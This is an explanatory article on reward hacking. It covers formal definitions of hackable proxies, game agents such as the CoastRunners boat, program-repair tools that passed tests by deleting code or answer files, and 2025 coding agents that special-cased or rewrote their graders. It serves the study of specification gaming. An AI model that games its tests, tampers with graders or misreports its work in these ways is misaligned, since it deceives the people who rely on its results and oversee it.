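# Reward exploitation in AI systems, from game agents to coding agents

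## What rewards, proxies and tests are

Reward hacking is a failure in which an AI system gets a high score in a way its designer did not intend, usually without doing what the score stood for. In the standard early example, from 2016, an agent in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon collecting points and never finished the race. By 2025, researchers were also using the term for language models that write software, some of which rewrote the programs that graded them. A game score, a user's rating and a count of passed tests are all proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for something people want but cannot measure as easily.

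### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and the only feedback the system gets is a number called the reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject, describes a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. At each step its battery is either high or low, and it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back and recharge. Each can earns a reward of +1. If the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward for that step is −3. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation, and the return is the total reward over a run.

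Suppose that a step of searching brings in two cans. One policy always searches, while another searches when the battery is high and recharges when it is low. Over four steps, with the battery dropping to low after the second, the policy that recharges earns 2, 2, 0 and 2, a return of 6. The policy that always searches runs the battery flat on the third step and earns 2, 2, −3 and 2, a return of 3. Training runs the policy many times and shifts it towards the actions that were followed by higher returns, so the robot can learn to recharge without being told to. A policy can also be stochastic, meaning that it picks actions by chance (search with probability 0.9, wait with probability 0.1). The quantity to maximise is then the expected return, the average over many runs.

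The textbook warns that an agent learns to maximise whatever the reward is, so a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. It also assumes that the reward is computed outside the agent and that the agent cannot change this computation at will. This is a harmless simplification for a can-collecting robot, but less harmless for a program that works in the same file system as the tests that score it.

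### Why designers reward a proxy

It would be best to reward only the real goal, but for most goals this is impossible. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, give the example of an office-cleaning robot. Its owner wants something like "I would be happy with this office if I spent a few hours inspecting it", but no one can carry out that inspection after every training run. The designer therefore uses a simpler check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The robot's sensors show it only part of the office, so the reward depends even more on appearances. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn that reward by closing its eyes.

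In another of their examples, a designer notices that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, so the designer rewards it for using bleach. The robot then pours bleach down the drain. This illustrates Goodhart's law, a rule from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Later writers split the law into four mechanisms.

Designers also add rewards to speed up learning. An untrained agent rewarded only at the finishing line may never reach it, so they give it smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out that these extra rewards can change which policy is best, and that this is what went wrong with the boat.

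### How language models come to have rewards

Language models are first trained without a reward set by a designer. In this stage, called pretraining, a developer adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it is good at predicting the next word or word fragment in an enormous quantity of text. The network also learns a good deal from this text about exams, software tests and people who cheat on them. In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning would not by default produce systems that pursue reward for its own sake, partly because a system early in training would have no concept of reward. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner withdraws that part of the argument because language models already have the concept when reinforcement learning begins.

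In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a language model's answers and pick the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains with the reward model's score as its reward. This is useful because, as Krakovna and colleagues note, people often find it easier to recognise a good outcome than to specify one. But the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and their quick judgments only approximate what they would think with more time and knowledge. Training can exploit errors in either approximation.

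Developers don't need the learned judge when a program can check the answer. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, train on such problems, including mathematics exercises with known results and programming exercises with tests. A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a fixed input and compares the output with the expected one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the whole reward as a short Python function. It saves the model's code and the tests in a temporary folder, runs the tests, and returns 1.0 if they pass and 0.0 if they fail or take longer than three seconds.

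Coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code and run commands over many steps, earn the same kind of reward on larger tasks. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team that builds Alibaba's Qwen models creates these tasks. The team starts from a real code change that resolved a reported issue in a project on the code-hosting site GitHub, and separates the repair from the tests that came with it. It restores the project to its state before the repair, has the agent work on it, and runs the tests on the result. To check the tests, the team requires that they fail on the broken project and pass once the original repair is in place.

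*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) says that unit tests dominate coding benchmarks because they are precise and reproducible. But unit tests check only the cases somebody thought of. If the only test of a sorting function supplies 3, 1, 2 and expects 1, 2, 3, a program that always returns 1, 2, 3 will pass. Researchers call this special-casing and look for it with held-out tests, which the agent never sees.

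Tests can also accept programs that are wrong through honest mistakes. *CodeMidas* (2026) cites two studies of this problem. EvalPlus enlarged existing test suites and exposed wrong programs that the originals had accepted. PatchDiff documented incorrect repairs that passed the tests of SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real software bugs. Other tests reject correct solutions. For example, the Qwen Team describes faulty tasks whose expected output contains a typing error.

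### Gaming, hacking and tampering

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome its author intended. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. They treat the training environment as part of the specification, so exploiting a simulator bug also counts as specification gaming.

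Amodei and colleagues use "reward hacking" to mean much the same thing, where the objective that the designer wrote down has an easy solution that formally maximises it but defeats its purpose. Their examples go further than the Lego block and include an agent that plays a board game and interferes with the sensor that counts the score. They call this wireheading, and Krakovna and colleagues call it reward tampering. For systems whose grader may be a script, another model or a person, "grader tampering" is a more useful term, and it covers any attempt to change, disable or deceive the grader itself. The arm that flipped the block did not tamper with its grader, because it left the height measurement working.

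Researchers have never settled on one set of terms. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses "reward gaming", while *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms. The larger change is that "reward hacking" no longer implies that the model receives a reward. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses the phrase for any way a model cheats on a task in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), and acknowledges in a footnote that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations. METR's explanation is that the models learned to cheat in training, where cheating was rewarded, and continued to do so in the evaluations.

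That is plausible, but it is an inference about training from behaviour outside training. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to conflating the exploitation of a faulty reward during training with "task gaming", which is cheating on a task set in the prompt. The essay argues that task gaming can have other sources and can appear even after training on perfectly accurate labels. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction with the phrase "deployment-time specification gaming".

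*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the term most broadly and does not require reinforcement learning. One of its examples is a set of models that learned to detect pneumonia on chest scans partly by recognising which hospitals had more cases, and that did much worse on unfamiliar scans. This does not resemble cheating in METR's sense. Readers of recent papers that use the term have to check what the proxy was and whether the system ever trained on it.

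### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. (The conference version bears the title *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, although its abstract still says "reward hacking".) Take a proxy reward and a true reward, and write J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) for the expected returns of a policy π under each. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ for which

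J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the proxy's return while lowering the true return, and an unhackable pair if no such change exists. Suppose the can-collecting robot gets its reward from a counter on its bin, while the people in the office care about cans cleared from the floor. The numbers in this example are invented.

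| Policy | Proxy return (cans counted) | True return (cans cleared) |
|---|---|---|
| A: wait by the charger | 2 | 2 |
| B: search the office | 6 | 6 |
| C: tip out the bin and collect the same cans again | 15 | 1 |

Moving from A to B improves both returns, so a designer who watched only that stage of training would be pleased with the counter. Moving from B to C raises the proxy return from 6 to 15 but lowers the true return from 6 to 1. That pair of policies is enough to make the counter hackable, whether or not training would ever reach C.

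Leaving something out of a reward does not always have this effect. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can either clean or leave each of three rooms, which gives it eight possible policies. Each clean room is worth one point to the owner, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. With this proxy, no switch from one policy to another raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, such a switch exists. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward, while cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both.

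The proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is no longer safe once the robot can choose its actions at random. For example, one policy might always clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (1 against 0.9) but has a lower true return (1 against 1.9).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them is constant, so that every policy earns the same from it, or if both rank all policies in the same order. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem allows both.) An agent can't learn anything from a constant reward, and a proxy that ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward is equivalent to it for choosing between policies.

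The proof is short for policies that can take their own past into account. If a pair is unhackable and neither reward is constant, some policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. These two can be mixed by following the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's return rises continuously from lowest to highest under both rewards. Any other policy therefore matches some mixture on the proxy and some mixture on the true reward. If these were different mixtures, one halfway between them would beat the policy on one reward and lose to it on the other, making the pair hackable. So each policy matches the same mixture on both rewards, and the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

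Skalse and colleagues show that if the set of policies is finite, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Considering only policies that score nearly the maximum, or only policies that are almost deterministic, does not make such a proxy possible.

They also call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts behaviours against a proxy even if training would never encounter them. A dishwashing robot could in principle neglect the dishes and solve climate change, which would score low on the proxy and very high on what people want, but no one needs to guard against that. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a looser test. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Optimising the proxy counts as reward hacking only if it leads to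 less true reward than the base policy earns. If B is the can-clearing robot's base policy, C is also reward hacking under this test, because it clears one can and B clears six.

Neither definition can be used to predict when a particular system will find a policy like C, or what that policy will look like. Predicting this requires studying cases, which differ in ways the mathematics leaves out. METR observes that the boat agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in its game were, or of how people meant the game to be played. A coding agent has been trained on a great deal of text about software tests and cheating on them, has the user's instructions in its input, and can sometimes open and edit the file that grades it. The question these cases raise is whether a coding agent's exploits are the same behaviour as the boat's in a more capable system, or a different phenomenon with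 the same name.

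## The CoastRunners boat and other game agents, 2016–2018

In 2016 OpenAI was using its Universe software to train and measure reinforcement learning agents on games, including CoastRunners, a motorboat race. Human players understand the goal as finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that this score would reflect the goal of finishing, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

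In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent steered into an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course in the normal way, so its behavior was not a failure to learn.

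In a later retelling, Krakovna and colleagues call the points for targets a shaping reward, which suggests that the researchers added them. By OpenAI's account, the points were the game's own score, written for people who already want to win the race. Designers of shaping rewards can follow a known rule, which is to reward each step towards the goal and subtract the same amount for each step back. A boat going in a circle then loses on one half of the circle what it gains on the other. OpenAI instead used a score designed for another purpose, which subtracted nothing for going back.

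### How training arrives at the loop

A made-up example shows why an agent would end up in the lagoon. Suppose a boat driven well from start to finish earns 1,000 points from the targets it hits. Suppose also that the lagoon has three targets worth 40 points each and that one circuit takes six seconds. A boat circling there earns 20 points a second, or 1,200 points in a 60-second run, which is 200 more than the boat that finishes.

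At the start of training, the boat steers more or less at random. It almost never gets far along the course, but occasionally it drifts into the lagoon and hits a target. That run earns 40 points, while most earn none, so the training algorithm makes the actions before the hit slightly more likely. More runs then reach the lagoon. In some of them, the boat happens to turn after one target and hit the next, or is still nearby when the first one reappears, and the algorithm strengthens those actions too. A clumsy circle that hits half the targets earns 600 points, more than the 500 a boat earns once it has learned to drive half the course.

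Once the boat circles well, it loses points as soon as it leaves the lagoon, and even a perfect race would not win them all back. Fire and collisions matter only if they lower the score. If they delayed the boat by two seconds in every run, circling would still earn 1,160 points. A 300-point bonus for crossing the finishing line would make the race worth more, at 1,300 points. But if someone then lengthened the runs to 70 seconds, circling would earn 1,400.

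Nothing in this process requires the agent to know what a race is for, and the score carries no trace of why somebody put targets on the water. (The models that METR tested in 2025 did show awareness that users would not want their cheating.)

In 2017 Leike and colleagues recreated the problem in a small grid with a track round it. The agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction and loses 1 point on every move. If it repeatedly steps on to an arrow and back off, it earns 1 point for every two moves, or 50 points over the 100 moves of a run. Sailing round the track earns the same. The researchers also measured how far the agent had gone round, but did not show it this measure. They trained two standard learning algorithms for a million moves at a time, and both learned to shuffle back and forth instead of completing laps. Since the two behaviours earn the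 same total reward, the algorithms probably learned to shuffle because they explore by making random moves, which are much more likely to produce a two-step shuffle than a whole lap. Leike and colleagues concede that the test can look unfair, because the agent is not told that shuffling is a less valid way to earn reward than sailing.

### A game bug, a Lego brick and a physics engine

Methods other than reinforcement learning also lead to such exploits. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play Atari games with evolution strategies, a simple method from the 1970s. Their program makes 798 copies of a network, adds random noise to each copy's 1.7 million weights and has each copy play one game. It then combines the 50 highest-scoring copies into the next network and repeats the process, without ever calculating which moves earned the points.

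In Q*bert, one of these games, the player finishes a level by hopping around a pyramid of platforms to change the colour of each one. One network completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. For a reason the researchers could not explain, the game did not move on to the second level. Instead, the platforms started to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million before the time limit. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of such stories co-written by Chrabaszcz, puts the previous record at around 24,000. It adds that the original developers of Q*bert, who had made a different version, did not know about the bug.

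The exploit was unreliable. The same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games that differed only in their starting conditions. The best Q*bert network averaged 263,242 points, which is about what eight games near a million and 22 poor ones would give. The network seems to have learned movements that triggered the bug from some starting conditions, and had no other way to score well when those movements failed.

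Another Q*bert network stopped trying to complete the level. Its character waited for an enemy to come close and then jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed and died, which earned points. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the character lost a life each time but earned enough points for an extra one, so the cycle could go on indefinitely. Lehman and colleagues say instead that the jump exploits a known bug, because the game fails to count it as a lost life. Under the first account, the agent followed the rules of a game whose scoring rewards strange play, while under the second it exploited a programming error.

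The robot arm known for flipping a Lego brick comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), in which Popov, Heess and colleagues tried to train a simulated arm to pick up one brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when rewarded only for a finished stack, so they used reward shaping, which also rewards intermediate steps. Their published scheme gives 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick, 0.25 for having it at least 3 cm above the table and 1 for a completed stack. They reasoned that the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it.

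While designing the rewards for a brick-stacking arm, the researchers calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm collected it by turning the brick over. In another attempt, the arm learned a grip that was useless for stacking. In a third, it picked up the brick but never stacked it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. The finished system stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

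Physics simulators used in robotics research can also contain loopholes. Lehman and colleagues describe a program that bred simulated robots, with soft bodies made of cells, for their ability to move. To save computing time, the simulator took larger time steps when a robot had few cells. The program produced very small robots, and their time steps were so large that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then corrected the error by pushing the cells upwards, and each push gave the robot energy it had not generated. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor. The researchers responded by raising the minimum body size, adding damping where a robot touched the ground and changing how the simulator chose its time steps.

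A case from 1997 in the same collection would have been far more dangerous in reality. A program was evolving controllers for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier, and it favoured smooth stops that put little stress on the aircraft and pilot. Some controllers produced a force so large that the number overflowed in the computer's memory and became zero. The simulator therefore gave a perfect score to what Lehman and colleagues call "an exceedingly poor solution to the actual problem".

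### Bad scores and bugs

These cases differ in whether the score or the simulator was at fault. Karl Sims ran into both problems in 1994, when he bred virtual creatures made of connected blocks. He scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping that they would learn to walk. Instead they grew tall and rigid and fell over, which covers ground quickly for a short time. The simulated physics was correct, but the score was a poor measure of walking. When Sims bred creatures to swim, speed was a sensible measure, but some of them twitched small body parts very fast because the simulator's errors in calculating rapid motion gave them free energy.

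The boat and the Lego brick resemble Sims's falling towers, since the game and the arm's simulator worked as their programmers intended. The blinking platforms, the vibrating robots and the aircraft brake resemble the twitching swimmers, since they all exploited bugs. The two kinds of fault need different repairs. Sims dealt with the falling by giving each creature time to settle before its movement counted, and with the twitching by correcting the physics. An exploit of a simulator bug is also useless outside the simulator, since a real robot cannot sink into a real floor and bounce out again. The boat's circling, however, would earn points in any faithful copy of CoastRunners.

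Krakovna and colleagues nevertheless count both as specification gaming. They argue that a simulator bug is a false assumption about the world that the designer never noticed making. They imagine a traffic-control system whose designers assume that the routing software has no security holes. The argument is persuasive as an account of causes. It also means that a coding agent that exploits a hole in its test program has decades-old precedents.

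Whether an exploit is a failure depends on what the researchers wanted. Chrabaszcz and colleagues list the Q*bert bug among their paper's contributions, as evidence of what their method can find. Krakovna and colleagues accept that when a game serves only to compare learning algorithms, it does not matter whether the agent wins through a loophole. Lehman and colleagues also include welcome surprises. One team wanted a six-legged robot to be able to walk with damaged legs, so the team searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The team thought it was impossible to walk with no foot ever touching the ground, but the program found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

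### The remedies OpenAI proposed

Researchers usually dealt with an exploit by closing the loophole, which was often enough but sometimes opened another. Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, bred creatures to jump and scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some grew into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored them on how high above the ground the block that started lowest rose. This produced creatures with a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole, which kicked off, toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, much the same trick as the flipped Lego brick.

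OpenAI suggested three more general remedies, all of which use information about the goal beyond the score. First, an agent could learn from demonstrations. Nearly everyone who plays CoastRunners tries to finish the course, so an agent that imitated them would too. Second, people could rate the agent's runs or share control with it. Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of such feedback might have prevented the circling. Third, through transfer learning, an agent could train on many similar games and infer a common-sense reward from them. That reward would give finishing a lot of weight, because finishing is important in most races.

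Clark and Amodei note that an agent using transfer learning might learn from racing games that driving off the road carries only a small penalty, and wrongly apply this where the consequences are worse. They also note that a neural network used to infer the reward may give very high scores to situations that correspond to no sensible goal. Of the other two remedies, pure imitation gives up the chance of finding play better than the demonstrators', which is much of the reason for using reinforcement learning, and human feedback, later the basis of RLHF, turned out to be exploitable too.

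### Collected failures and missing successes

Many people know these stories from lists. Victoria Krakovna, then a researcher at DeepMind, published the best-known list in April 2018. It combined 30 examples from earlier lists, and Krakovna asked readers to send in more. By April 2020 it had about 60. Krakovna included only clear hacks, not solutions that were merely poor.

A list like this is good evidence that exploits happen with many algorithms and tasks, and that competent researchers fail to foresee them. It cannot show how often they happen, because it leaves out agents that learned what their designers intended and agents that simply played badly. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained agents on eight Atari games and reported finding a bug only in Q*bert. Some of their other agents just played badly. In the submarine game Seaquest, most agents dived to the bottom, fired left and right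 and ran out of oxygen. In Enduro, they kept a car in the middle of the road and bumped into rivals. Other cases could be classified as either exploits or good play. In Alien, for example, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to the spot where new enemies appeared and collected points for each one it killed.

Selection also hides exploits. Lehman and colleagues observe that papers conventionally report the final, successful experiments as if they were the only ones, so stories like these mostly passed between researchers by word of mouth. Popov and colleagues covered their three failed rewards in a single sentence and a video. An exploit also has to look odd before anyone investigates it. Krcah discovered the toppling poles by watching creatures whose jumps had scored nearly ten times as high as before. A trick that raised the score by 5% and looked like ordinary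 jumping would probably have gone unnoticed. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, which favours surprising and funny cases.

For these reasons, the growth of Krakovna's list from 30 examples to 60 does not show that exploits were becoming more common. The list may have grown only because more people had heard of it. To measure a rate, researchers have to count every trial, including those with no exploit. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty rewards and reported the outcome of each. In five of the nine, the agents did worse by the true measure, but this is not the rate at which ordinary rewards fail, since Pan and colleagues introduced the faults on purpose.

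## Program repair tools that passed tests by deleting code

Years before language models wrote code, tools built to fix bugs without a programmer were producing broken programs that passed all their tests. These tools came from a branch of software engineering called automatic program repair. Researchers later re-examined the field's published successes and counted how many were real, so the evidence goes beyond anecdotes.

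### How GenProg searches for a repair

The best-known repair tool, GenProg, first appeared in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009). A user gives it a program with a bug and a set of tests. The program passes most of the tests but fails at least one because of the bug. GenProg makes 40 copies of the program and changes them at random, by deleting a statement, swapping it for another or inserting another after it. It uses only statements already in the program, on the theory that a program that forgets a check in one place probably makes it in another. It mostly changes statements that run only during the failing test.

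GenProg scores each copy by the tests it passes. In the 2009 experiments, an ordinary test was worth 1 point and the test for the bug was worth 10. Copies with higher scores are more likely to supply the next generation, which GenProg changes again. The search ends when a copy passes every test. GenProg then removes the changes that copy does not need, and the remaining changes are the patch.

The ordinary tests check that a patch preserves the rest of the program's behavior. Weimer and colleagues describe a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers but never stops running when the first number is 0. A version that just prints the second number and stops would pass a test with 0 and 55, but given 1,071 and 1,029 it would print 1,029 instead of 21. Under the scoring rule, a version that passed the bug test and failed all five ordinary tests would earn 10 points, while the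 original program would earn 5. Such a version is rejected only because the final patch must pass every test.

GenProg found patches for all ten C programs in the study, which totaled 63,000 lines. A successful search took about three minutes on average and tried 37 versions. But Weimer and colleagues warned that the method "aggressively prunes functionality" that no test covers. One of the programs was a web server that attackers could take over through POST requests, which browsers use to submit forms. When the researchers left out the one test that sent a POST request, GenProg's repair disabled POST requests altogether, but with that test included, the repair kept the feature. Weimer and colleagues thought disabling POST requests was a reasonable quick fix, since it stopped the attack.

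### Empty lists and missing files

In later experiments, GenProg's repairs exposed flaws in the tests. Lehman and colleagues, including GenProg co-creators Weimer and Stephanie Forrest, report that MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried the tool on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

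Another experiment scored programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs got perfect scores at once, although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files when it ran. The scoring function gave full marks when the files were missing, so every program in that population got a perfect score. The 2009 paper had warned of a similar risk, that a program that removes a temporary file might evolve into one that deletes every file on the computer.

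Weimer gave more examples in a 2013 conference talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. Some programs evaded a limit meant to catch infinite loops by sleeping forever, which uses no processor time. Others killed the process that had started them, or sent developers so much email that Amazon, whose computers ran the experiments, warned the researchers that they looked like spammers. Weimer suggested that anyone writing tests for a repair tool should ask whether a program that is empty, never finishes, or always crashes could pass them.

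Lehman and colleagues write that in all these cases, improving the scoring or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs. The results were much worse in a check of GenProg's largest published experiment.

### Recounting the repairs

*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt et al., 2012) reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real programs for $8 each. For *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues applied the patches and compared the programs' output with the correct output. They did the same for the related tools RSRepair, which makes random changes without evolution, and AE, which makes no random choices.

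| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Gave the right output on the tests | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Amounted to a single deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |
| Correct | 5 | 4 | 3 |

GenProg's five correct patches fixed 2 of the 105 bugs. They were also deletions, which happened to be the right repair for both bugs.

Because of faults in the grading, three-quarters of the patches that GenProg accepted had actually failed its tests. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, and did not check the image it produced. The script that ran the tests for PHP, a programming language, was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it with the patched version of PHP being tested. If the patch made PHP crash, the script crashed too, and GenProg's scoring program counted the crash as a pass.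 Only 29 of the 196 PHP patches gave the right output on the tests.

Deleting a feature often satisfied the whole test suite because one test exposed a bug in the feature and no other test used it. One libtiff bug was in a check for numbers too large to store. GenProg's patches removed the check, which reopened an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the machine.

Qi and colleagues then built a tool called Kali that can only remove functionality. It deletes code, makes a condition always true or always false, or makes a function return early. Kali found correct patches for 3 of the 105 bugs and test-passing patches for 27. GenProg, which uses evolutionary search, did worse, with correct patches for 2 bugs and test-passing patches for 18.

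Two members of the team, Fan Long and Martin Rinard, were also developing rival repair tools, so they stood to gain if GenProg did poorly. The evidence is still strong, because GenProg's own developers chose the 105 bugs and each incorrect GenProg patch has a test that exposes its fault. Qi and colleagues also cite a separate study of Java bugs, which could confirm only 8 of 42 test-passing patches as correct.

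Qi and colleagues fixed the faulty grading, added tests that the bad patches failed, and reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. They added tests to catch those, and the next run produced no patches. The likely reason is that GenProg can only delete and rearrange existing statements, and most of these bugs needed something else. One rival tool could generate correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could have generated only 3 of those patches. GenProg therefore probably had no way to do the intended task for most of these bugs, unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which could have finished the race.

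### A wrong patch that passes every test

Some bad patches get through tests that work exactly as intended. Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), studied homework from a beginners' programming course. One exercise asked for a function that returns the median, or middle value, of three numbers. One student's attempt passed five of six tests, but gave no answer for the inputs 2, 0 and 1. GenProg produced this patched version (the variable names are simplified):

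```c
int median(int a, int b, int c) {
    if (a == b || a == c || (c < a && a < b))
        return a;
    if (b < a)
        return c;
    if (b == c || (a < b && b < c) || (c < b && b < a))
        return b;
    if (a < c && c < b)
        return c;
}
```

The student's version had correctly returned `a` when `b < a` and `a < c`. GenProg's version drops half of that check and returns `c` when `b < a`. In the six tests, the first number is larger than the second only once, in the test with 2, 0 and 1, and there the third number happens to be the median. The patched function therefore passes all six tests. The course instructor had separately written seven other tests, which GenProg did not use for this repair. Three of them show the damage:

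| Input | Median | Student's version | GenProg's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 6 | 6 | no answer | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The repair raised the program's score from five to six out of six on the tests used to produce it, but lowered the score from six to five out of seven on the instructor's tests. If the instructor's tests represent the true reward, the two sets of tests are a hackable pair as Skalse and colleagues define the term.

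### Overfitting

Smith and colleagues called this overfitting, a machine learning term for a model that fits its training data closely but does badly on new data. They gave the tools one set of tests and held back another, and used 778 faulty student programs for the main comparison. The median GenProg patch passed every test in the first set and 75% of the held-out tests. Tests that covered more of a program's behaviour led to better patches. If a program already passed most of its tests, repairing it was at least as likely to break something as to fix it. Taking a vote among several patches for the same bug did not help GenProg.

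The students overfitted too. While working on an exercise, they could see how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, but not the tests themselves. Their finished programs often failed the held-out tests, and their results were not statistically significantly different from the tools'.

*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Long and Rinard, 2016) explains why wrong patches are so common. Long and Rinard examined the patches that their own two tools could reach for 69 real bugs. The tools could reach no correct patch for 45 of the bugs, and only one for most of the others. Incorrect patches that passed all the tests were typically hundreds of times as common as correct ones, and sometimes a thousand times. For PHP, which had at least ten times as many tests as any other program in the study, incorrect patches were only tens of times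 as common.

When the tools could try more kinds of change, they could generate correct patches for more bugs, but they often found fewer of them. There were more candidates to test, and a wrong patch was more likely to pass before the search reached the correct one. Long and Rinard concluded that a repair tool needs information besides the tests. Their tool Prophet ranks candidates by how much they resemble past repairs by human programmers. Its first patch to pass the tests was correct for 15 of the 69 bugs, compared with one for GenProg.

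Researchers now distinguish plausible patches, which pass the available tests, from correct ones. *ComPass* (2026) counts a plausible patch as correct only if it behaves the same way as the developer's intended fix, and calls it overfitting otherwise. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites a measurement in which 73% to 81% of patches for two collections of C programs were overfitting. Researchers have also built tools meant to detect overfitting patches automatically. Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026) compared several of these tools in realistic conditions in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* and found that they offer limited practical benefit. They urge researchers to check that any new detector does better than picking patches at random.

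In their retrospective *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, GenProg's creators Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) accept that tests only describe part of what a program should do, but think that requiring a match with the developer's fix is probably too strict. One GenProg patch stopped an attack on the directory server OpenLDAP by removing a faulty loop, which left the server unable to handle request tags above 127. The server defines only 30 tags, so nobody would notice. In another experiment, a patch closed a security hole in PHP but also disabled replacing a single character in text. When the researchers replayed 12,000 past requests to a real website, the share that came out differently was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Deleting a rarely used feature may be a good repair for a server under attack with no programmer on hand, but it is harder to defend counting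 such a patch as a fixed bug in a paper.

### Tampering without intent

In the same 2013 talk, Weimer compared program repair to a child who gets into the bath and then says that nobody mentioned washing. The comparison fits the results well, but the child knows what the parent meant. GenProg's search uses only the program's code, a record of which lines run during each test, and a score. It has no description of what the program is for or why someone wrote the tests, so it cannot distinguish a sorting program that sorts from one that returns an empty list if both pass.

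GenProg deleted the answer files and produced crashes that the grader recorded as passes. A person who did either on purpose would be tampering with the grader. This required only that the program under test could affect its own grading and that the search kept whatever scored best. Long and Rinard's counts show that hundreds of wrong programs can pass for every right one, so a search that cannot tell them apart will usually stop at a wrong one.

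A deleted answer file or a disabled test is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a system understood what it was doing. This also applies to the coding agents that special-cased their tests in 2025, though they may or may not have been doing the same thing as GenProg. Unlike GenProg, those agents could read the tests and the instructions. GenProg also started fresh on each bug, so a trick that worked on one program could not make it more likely to cheat on the next.

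## How models trained on human feedback exploited their judges

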